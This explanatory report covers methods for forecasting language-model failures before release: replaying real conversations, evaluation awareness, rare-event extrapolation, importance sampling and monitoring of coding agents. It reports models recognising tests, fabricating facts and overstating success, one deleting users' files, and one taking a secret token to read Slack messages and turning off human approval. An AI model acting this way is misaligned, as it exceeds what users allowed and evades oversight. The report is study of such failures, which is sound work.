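A developer can check the replay environment before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations, since its real failure rates are already known. OpenAI now does this, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2. The published check covers only forbidden content, so it doesn't show whether the replay would now predict calculator hacking accurately.

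The choice of conversations to replay can still skew the forecast. For the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers drew conversations from a long period to cover more situations, but now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

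### Finding failures that nobody has listed

The replay was better at discovering calculator hacking than at measuring it. An automated audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before users did. This is a single retrospective success, and the failure was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered a third hypothesis, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about one in 35,000 responses. They based this limit on the sample size. In 700,000 responses, a failure at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If there were up to 10 unknown kinds of failure at that rate, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than 10 times is at most 10 × 0.5%, or 5%.

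The audit of real conversations found no new kinds of failure, as predicted. But the calculation assumes that the audit detects every kind of failure that appears at least 10 times. If it misses subtle ones, the hypothesis could be false no matter how large the sample is.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

A realistic replay should also reduce evaluation awareness, meaning a model's awareness that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check for behaviour such as deception or sabotage.

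Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also used monitors to search the model's chain of thought for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee it (metagaming).

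| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Standard evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests, 0% in ability tests |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The first row is the most striking but the least informative about behaviour, because a model can recognise a test and still answer it honestly. The standard evaluations included competition mathematics and coding exercises, and the copy usually recognised them by their format, such as an exam-style question. Many of the real conversations it classed as tests came from people trying out the model or doing school assignments.

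The chain of thought gives better evidence that awareness matters. A monitor rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly reasoning about grading and oversight affected the model's decisions. The ratings averaged 51 and 73 in the two groups of alignment tests, and below 0.1 in both real and replayed conversations.

On all three measures, models suspected they were being tested slightly less in the replay than in real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that this was because tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test, and were less common in the replay.

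The experiment also tested an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue from another model's answers, which might reveal that the conversation is a replay. In September, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from other models, so part of the gap may reflect how readily Astra mentions testing. The replayed tasks also relied on simulated tools, which add further clues that the model is being tested.

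### WildChat, a substitute for outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its users' conversations, because they are private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their anonymised chats released.

The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. If a failure's real rate is 50 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 20 or 122 from WildChat, and about 29 or 88 from recent data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

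Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either, although some categories depend on it. For example, a fact counts as fabricated only if the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't true. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and found clearer limits. The error was less than a factor of about 11 for 95% of the forecasts. But in the six categories most closely tied to long tasks and tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Even so, these 2023 chats triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the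 same rate as real use did, although their writers could not have had that failure in mind.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat conversations and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any response it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages elaborate tests of dangerous behaviour, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97).

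That agreement is hard to interpret. Everyday chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs dangerous behaviour, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as overconfidence. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also worry that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the grader with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but OpenAI also made o3, so this doesn't rule out a shared bias. A grader from another company would be a better check.

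An outside auditor can therefore tell roughly which failures are common and which models have more of them, but can't verify the forecasts, because only the developer has the real rates. For OpenAI's models, outsiders can use the published forecast errors as a guide to accuracy. No other company appears to have published a comparable check, and WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well because its users were talking to earlier versions of them.

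### Grader errors that make a forecast look better

The replay forecasts how often a grader will flag a response, which may differ from how often the model fails. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two counts comparable, but it can also hide a bad forecast. Suppose the true rate of a failure is 5 per 100,000 in the replay and 15 in real use, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 3. If the grader also wrongly flags 10 harmless responses per 100,000 in both settings, the measured rates are 15 and 25, and the forecast appears to be too low by a factor of only 1.7. The false flags would also make a tripling of the failure rate from one model to the next look like a much smaller rise.

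Changing the method can shift the measured rates even more. In April 2026, OpenAI predicted that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses would violate its harassment policy. In July, after major changes to its method, it predicted 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next series. Yet its replays of the two models showed no significant difference in harassment. Most of the drop therefore probably came from the change in method, and a reader comparing the two system cards could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had cut harassment by 85%.

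Protecting privacy can also cause errors. OpenAI automatically removes identifying details from conversations before replaying them, and it publishes only totals. It suspects that removing these details led graders to see fabricated facts where there were none, and that the effect may have differed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. A comparison of the two models could then show a false increase in fabricated facts.

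Graders may also become less reliable as models change. They need the chain of thought to recognise several kinds of deception, so a model that reveals less of its reasoning will appear to deceive less. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Transformer, a publication about AI, called the launch irresponsible, arguing that the evidence for Astra's good behaviour was questionable because the model often recognised tests and could control what its reasoning showed. The article doesn't discuss the chat forecasts, but hidden reasoning would weaken them too. Test recognition is probably a smaller problem for the forecasts, if replayed chats remain as hard to recognise as they were for GPT-5.2.

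### Forecasts in OpenAI's release decisions

OpenAI first published such forecasts as a pilot with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It described them as a check for serious deterioration that would prompt further investigation. The forecasts cover the model without its filters and other safeguards, so OpenAI expected fewer bad responses to reach users than forecast. With GPT-5.5 in April, it called the method experimental and warned of significant biases.

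By July the company had more confidence in the method. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It judged that the increase did not materially change the model's risk and went ahead with the release. It compared a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, instead of with the old model's real rates, to reduce the effect of flaws in the environment. But it treated a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and didn't correct for testing several categories. With 10 categories, an average of one would appear significant even if nothing had changed.

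The last step of the method is to check the forecasts against real use. OpenAI did not do this for its published GPT-5.5 forecasts, because it had changed the method too much for a fair comparison. It said it would make such checks a priority in future. For now, GPT-5.4 is the only model for which outsiders can compare forecasts registered in advance with the results.

Use of the method also remains uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists only hard prompts in its section on forbidden content. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again assessed chat safety with hard prompts and used replay for its employees' coding tasks.

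OpenAI presents the replay as a supplement to testing with hard prompts and deliberate attacks on the model. One reason is that the samples in these experiments were too small to measure failures that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages, and some of the most harmful failures may be far rarer.

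## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a test of one million. If conversations are independent and the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

A failure that occurs on average once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a test of one million conversations, and a 63% chance in a test of 10 million. By the rule of three, a 95% chance requires a test of about 30 million. A service with a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures.

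Measuring how often a rare failure occurs takes far more data than seeing it once. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million random samples. By comparison, OpenAI's largest replay sample had 700,000 conversations. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such rates from smaller tests, either by extrapolating from near misses or by testing risky inputs more often and correcting for the oversampling.

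### Elicitation probability

*Forecasting Rare LLM Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, takes the first approach. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to it shows a particular behaviour. If that probability is one in 10,000, a single test will almost certainly miss the behaviour, but the query is still far more likely to produce it than a query at one in a trillion. The method uses this difference.

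Such near misses are common, at least in small models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

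If the behaviour is one exact sentence, researchers can calculate its elicitation probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. If many different answers would count, they have to ask repeatedly and count the failures. Three harmful answers in 500 attempts, for example, give an estimate of 0.6%. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and 500 attempts will usually miss a failure with a one-in-a-million probability.

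### Extending a line from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher score means a riskier query. The researchers then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

Here *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The riskiest of *n* queries should score close to the level that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives

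ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in 100 million. These represent roughly the riskiest query in 1,000 and the riskiest in 100. A line through the two points has *a* = −3.32 and *b* = −14.28. (The real method uses all ten points.)

| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability | Source |
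|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 32% | Forecast |

No query in the test failed, and none had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. Even so, the forecast is that a million queries would include one that fails about a third of the time.

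We can expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random numbers tends towards one of three types of distribution, much as their average tends towards a bell curve. For one of these types, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of *S* falls in a straight line at high scores.

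No theorem guarantees that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel group. Jones and colleagues support this assumption with an analogy: trying more queries and keeping the riskiest is a crude form of optimisation, and language models' errors tend to follow power laws as optimisation increases. The main evidence for the method is therefore how well its forecasts match data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

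In the first set of experiments, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous biological and chemical substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with results from 10,000 to 90,000 others. In the second set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that gave it a chance to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. These experiments varied the system prompt, using about 100,000 versions.

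The next table compares the method's average error with that of a log-normal fit, which assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The errors are also measured on a logarithmic scale, and 0 would be perfect.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest elicitation probability | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Dangerous information: share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.80 | 3.66 |
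| Dangerous information: chance of at least one failure | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel method's advantage over the log-normal fit is largest when forecasting frequencies, because a modest error in the height of the tail becomes a huge error in how many queries cross a threshold. The log-normal fit also tended to underestimate risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice on a single question were too low about nine times in 10, compared with one time in four for the Gumbel method.

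Testers can easily overlook the risk in the third row. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of 10 of the true value when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. For misaligned choices, the forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But forecasts matter most when no system prompt in the test has made the misaligned choice more likely than not. In those cases the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method, a much smaller advantage.

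A more realistic experiment accepted any answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku that contained a key part of the dangerous information, so the researchers had to sample answers repeatedly to estimate the probability of eliciting one. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast was also above 50% three-quarters of the time. This is the forecast's sensitivity as a warning, but a developer would also need to know how often it gives a false alarm.

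Jones and colleagues also used forecasts to plan automated red-teaming, in which one model searches for queries that make another misbehave. A tester with a fixed budget can generate many queries with a cheaper model or fewer with a better one. Choosing by forecast identified the more productive option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% where the options differed by a factor of more than 100.

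These experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most about a thousand, because checking a forecast requires running the larger set of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The forecasts in the red-teaming experiment also tended to be slightly too high, more so the further they extrapolated.

### When real queries leave the line

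The method assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, that the tail stays straight, and that users don't adapt to the model. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the first two assumptions more severely. They used real WildChat prompts labeled toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

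In one example, chosen because its error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times as large as the test set. Models following templates wrote the queries in Anthropic's experiments, so those queries were probably more alike than real ones. That would explain why the line worked better in those experiments.

Random sampling from the right distribution doesn't prevent this problem. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts ended in text that an algorithm had optimised to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 almost always contained some. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts gives no information about the optimised ones. When the researchers also limited the test to the mildest kind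 of prompt, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

Even with only one kind of query, the tail may curve. The forecast will be too low if risk grows faster than the line and too high if it grows more slowly. The curve is easy to miss with only a few points. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of text from four open models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model appeared to change the tail's shape considerably, by 0.28 on a standard index. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A standard test of fit did not detect a problem with the smaller sample.

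Zhou also found that the tails looked very heavy when toxicity was measured on a scale from 0 to 1, because scores piled up near the top. On an unbounded scale, the tails were light and close to the Gumbel type. This gives the straight line some indirect support, but the estimates for two of the four models were slightly below the Gumbel value, which would make a forecast too high.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the related shortcut of fitting a line to the success rate over repeated attempts at the same tasks. The points on the line are not independent because they come from the same samples, and a pattern that dominates at small numbers of attempts may disappear at large ones. Both warnings also apply to a line through the ten highest scores of one test. The paper's method models how difficulty varies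 between tasks and predicts better from small samples, but it too assumes that attempts don't build on earlier ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned small models to make their riskiest scores follow the line, which cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The training needs safeguards, because without them one model became more predictable by becoming worse, with its highest chance of leaking the password rising from about 11% to over 50%.

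### What a determined attacker changes

An attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the request breaks the assumption that users don't adapt. The attacker's queries come from a different distribution than the test queries, and each depends on the one before. The tail of their distribution might still follow a straight line, but a test without such queries can't establish where that line lies.

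Simply rewording a harmful request can make a model much more likely to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the most harmful wording. Based on the original wording, this request would seem practically safe in a forecast, but an attacker could find the dangerous wording by trying only a few dozen variants.

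Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such shifts. They suggest updating the forecast with live queries, which would at least include the attacks people are currently trying. The number of ordinary queries a model has handled safely does little to predict how it will respond to a new attack.

### Testing risky inputs more often

Developers who know roughly where failures occur can include more of those inputs in the test and then weight the results to match real use. In stratified sampling, they divide the inputs into groups and sample some groups more heavily. Importance sampling does the same for individual inputs or outputs. In both cases,

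weight = probability in real use / probability in the test

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's real conversations are on risky topics, but a developer draws half of a 10,000-conversation test from them.

| | Risky topics | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real conversations | 1% | 99% |
| Share of test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 |
| Conversations tested | 5,000 | 5,000 |
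| Failures found | 50 | 0 |

Estimated failure rate = (50 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) / 10,000 = 0.01%

An ordinary random test of the same size would have found about one failure instead of 50. But without the weights, the failure rate would appear to be 0.5%, 50 times too high. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real conversations, avoids this mistake by calculating rates for ordinary traffic only from a sample drawn in proportion to that traffic.

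A wrong weight distorts the result just as directly. If risky topics actually make up 3% of conversations, their weight should be 0.06, and the true failure rate is 0.03%. The developer's estimate is then a third of the true rate, and a larger test would not correct it.

The zero failures in the other column are also weak evidence. By the rule of three, the failure rate on other topics could be as high as 0.06%, six times the overall estimate, and a single failure there would have tripled that estimate. Sampling risky topics more heavily therefore works well only if nearly all failures occur in them. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also warns that dividing inputs into groups works less well when the groups are only weakly related to errors.

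### Weights from a platform's own records

Social media companies use this approach to measure how often people see forbidden content. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company samples more heavily where violations are more likely, and publishes only an upper limit when it finds too few violations for a precise estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's daily system, which picks posts with a probability that depends on their views and on a risk score from another model. In three policy areas, this made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as large.

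Pinterest's system sets the sampling probabilities and counts every view, so it can calculate the weights from its own records. A poor risk score then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When the company changes the risk model, it also runs the old one and checks that the two estimates agree. A developer that replays logged conversations could also calculate the weights from its records, but one that writes its own test prompts has to guess how common each kind is in real use.

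Grading errors remain a problem even with perfect weights. If a grader has sensitivity *r* and false positive rate *f*, Dobi and colleagues give the standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 90% flags 0.109% of messages. If its false positive rate is 0.100%, the true failure rate is 0.010%, but if its false positive rate is 0.105%, the true failure rate is only 0.004%. When failures are this rare, an error of 0.005 percentage points in the grader's measured false positive rate can more than halve the estimated failure rate.

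### Making rare answers common

Importance sampling can also target a model's answers. Angell and colleagues created less safe versions of their models by altering the models' internal activity, sampled answers from those versions, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each time that answer appears counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

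The estimate leaves out any harmful answer that the original model can produce but the unsafe version can't, however many samples the researchers take. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the original model back into the unsafe one. They also need access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to inputs, using variants of school mathematics problems. Failures were highly concentrated. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. A sampling method that learned to favour such inputs needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling, although the reduction was less than fourfold in one case. The researchers knew the exact probability of every variant because they had generated them all, but no developer knows these probabilities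 for real conversations.

An earlier paper, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), also found that importance sampling beat a form of extrapolation on small models, and that both beat random sampling. But that extrapolation used the models' internal activity, so the result doesn't show whether importance sampling beats the Anthropic method. Schwarzer and Niekum object that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Extrapolation can avoid this danger by working from near misses alone.

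Other methods approach a rare failure in stages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts sampling towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure, so it doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) raises the severity threshold step by step and multiplies the probabilities of passing each step. If 10% of the remaining prompts pass at each of three steps, and 30% of those left reach the final threshold, the estimated failure rate is 0.1^3 × 0.3, or 0.03%.

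Eshra and colleagues needed only the models' answers to test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long responses, and used as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts came from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into strings of words. They warn that the resulting probabilities can be used to compare models, but not to estimate how often real users would see the failure.

Importance sampling and extrapolation can also be combined. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using precise estimates for individual queries as inputs to the Anthropic forecast. Angell and colleagues tried a similar combination on 7,725 paraphrased requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the test was easy, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and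 the random split probably put paraphrases of most requests in both groups.

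## AI agents at work: simulated tools, severity and the risks of realistic tests

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a company database or a computer's command line. It chooses a step, receives the result and chooses the next, until it finishes the task or gives up. An agent can do harm directly through its tools, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it.

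A coding task can involve hundreds of steps, so small error rates add up. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a serious error, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 200-step task is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

If two companies used the same agent, one that reported errors per step would appear about 180 times as safe as one that reported the share of tasks with an error. The result of each step depends on files, permissions and online services outside the conversation, so a command that clears a temporary folder on one computer may delete a year's work on another.

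In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their files. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* reports that the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his home directory during a cleanup task. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the model typically tried to redefine the setting that points to the user's home directory, so that it could use a temporary one, and deleted the real one by mistake. He said this happened most often when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Another user, the developer Joey Kudish, recovered his files from backups, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The harm from such a mistake depends on the user's set-up as well as on the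 model.

### What organisations measure

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied how organisations build and check their agents. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described systems in production or pilot use. All survey questions were optional, so some results are based on far fewer answers.

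| Practice | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| People check the outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Another model grades the outputs | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Fixed rules check the outputs | 42% | 31 survey answers |
| Team has no benchmark for its agent | 75% | 20 interviews |

The 74% represents 23 of 31 respondents, who came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be from about 57% to 86%. Teams often combined methods. In some teams, a model scored its confidence in each output, and experts checked those with low scores plus a random sample of the rest.

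Teams most often measured an agent's benefit by how long a task took from start to finish. This is easy to record, but it can mislead if timing stops before anyone has checked the result. Suppose an agent takes 5 minutes to do a job that takes a person an hour. If checking takes 20 minutes and one job in five has to be redone by hand, the average time is 5 + 20 + 12 = 37 minutes, and the saving falls from 92% to 38%.

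Only 39% of teams had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. A later review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), found that most sources on monitoring generative AI describe a method without evaluating it, and that few measure its effects on people or business results. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) adds that an agent can pass every benchmark while its intended users abandon it. Commercial monitoring platforms record each step, its cost and its graded quality, but they would show that abandonment only as an unexplained fall in use.

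### When people see one record in a million

At the leading AI companies, people review very little of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's own reports that only 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding runs were escalated for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50. Flags make up one or two in every thousand records, so at two per thousand the share that people read is

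50 / (100,000 / 0.002) = 50 / 50 million = 0.0001%

This is compatible with the 74% that Pan and colleagues found, because they counted every team that uses human review, even if it covers little of the work.

People who read only flagged records can't learn what the monitor misses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that they also check a sample of unflagged cases. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of a million tasks, 200 of them correctly. Reviewers then check 1,000 unflagged tasks at random and find two problems. At that rate, the 999,000 unflagged tasks contain about 2,000 problems, so the monitor caught about 200 of 2,200, a sensitivity of 9%. Because this estimate is based on only two problems, the number missed could be anywhere from about 240 to 7,200. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 45%, so it is very unlikely that the monitor catches most problems.

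Reviewers make mistakes too, especially when they have too much to read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the agent. The overrule rate is hard to interpret alone. Reviewers who overrule 1% of actions may be catching every error of an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, or half the errors of one that is wrong 2% of the time. An organisation can find out which by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

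### Replaying coding tasks with simulated tools

OpenAI's replay method is harder to apply to agents, because the files and online services a task depends on may have changed since the task was first run. An unreleased model could work on live systems instead, but it might delete data or leak secrets during the test.

Williams and colleagues solved this by using another language model to simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees, sampled uniformly from those whose code the company could restore. When the candidate model issued a command, the simulator used four aids to write the response that the real tool would probably have given.

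| Aid | How it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the original task | Repeated commands get the original response, including errors such as a lost connection | The new model may take a different path |
| The code as it stood at the time | The simulator can run commands in an isolated copy and return the real results | Some commands need a network or an outside service |
| Store of past tool responses | Shows what each tool's responses normally look like | The examples come from other tasks |
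| Read-only network access | The simulator can look up what a service would probably return | The service may have changed since the original task |

Reproducing tool errors in a simulation matters because unexpected failures often lead models to misbehave. If every simulated tool worked, an agent could look safer than it is.

To test the simulation's realism, the researchers gave a judge model the start of a task and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

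The judge therefore could not reliably tell the simulated endings from the real ones, but the test was fairly lenient. The judge and simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. The researchers had also tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge, although they strengthened the judge in the same eight rounds. An average near 50% can also hide errors in both directions, because the judge would get the same score if half the simulated endings were obvious fakes and the other half looked more natural than the real ones.

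A simulated tool response can also be plausible but wrong. If the simulator accepts a command that a real database would have refused, the record looks normal, but evaluators never see how the agent reacts to a refusal. Comparing rates of misbehaviour in simulation and real use is a more direct check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, each category of misbehaviour was about as common as in real use. This supports using the simulation to estimate common failures, but gives little evidence about rare ones.

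Two later tests used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and it picked the simulated ending in 42% and 42.6% of pairs. The drop from 49.5% could mean that the simulation had become less realistic or that the new judge was better at spotting fakes.

### The 54,000-task comparison for GPT-6 Astra

For the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI used simulated tools to compare the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Both models wrote a new final turn for every task. An automated monitor then assigned each turn a severity level from 0 to 4.

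| Severity | Meaning | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Less serious misbehaviour, such as overstating success | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 | Actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| 4 | Part of a broader misaligned plan | 0 | 0 |

The 53% drop at level 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models were equally prone to such actions, a split as uneven as 73 to 34 would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. However, the data are compatible with a drop of anywhere from about 30% to 69%. No tasks were flagged at level 4, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to one in 18,000 tasks.

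In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to find out why some notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour and fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off human approval of its actions. In both cases, Astra was doing the assigned job by means the user had not approved. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though its total was lower.

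The comparison depends on the monitor catching the same share of each model's misbehaviour. The monitor judges partly by a model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious actions but only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 and 85, and the improvement would almost disappear. These percentages are invented, but people would have to check many thousands of unflagged tasks to rule them out, because serious actions are so rare.

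Evaluation awareness is a smaller worry here. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it more than three times as often as Sol's, but when OpenAI left out every task where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of customers, so the results mainly concern risk inside the company. Its launch announcement, *Safety overview* (2026), cites the halving as evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but omits this warning and the underlying rates.

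### Using severity in a release decision

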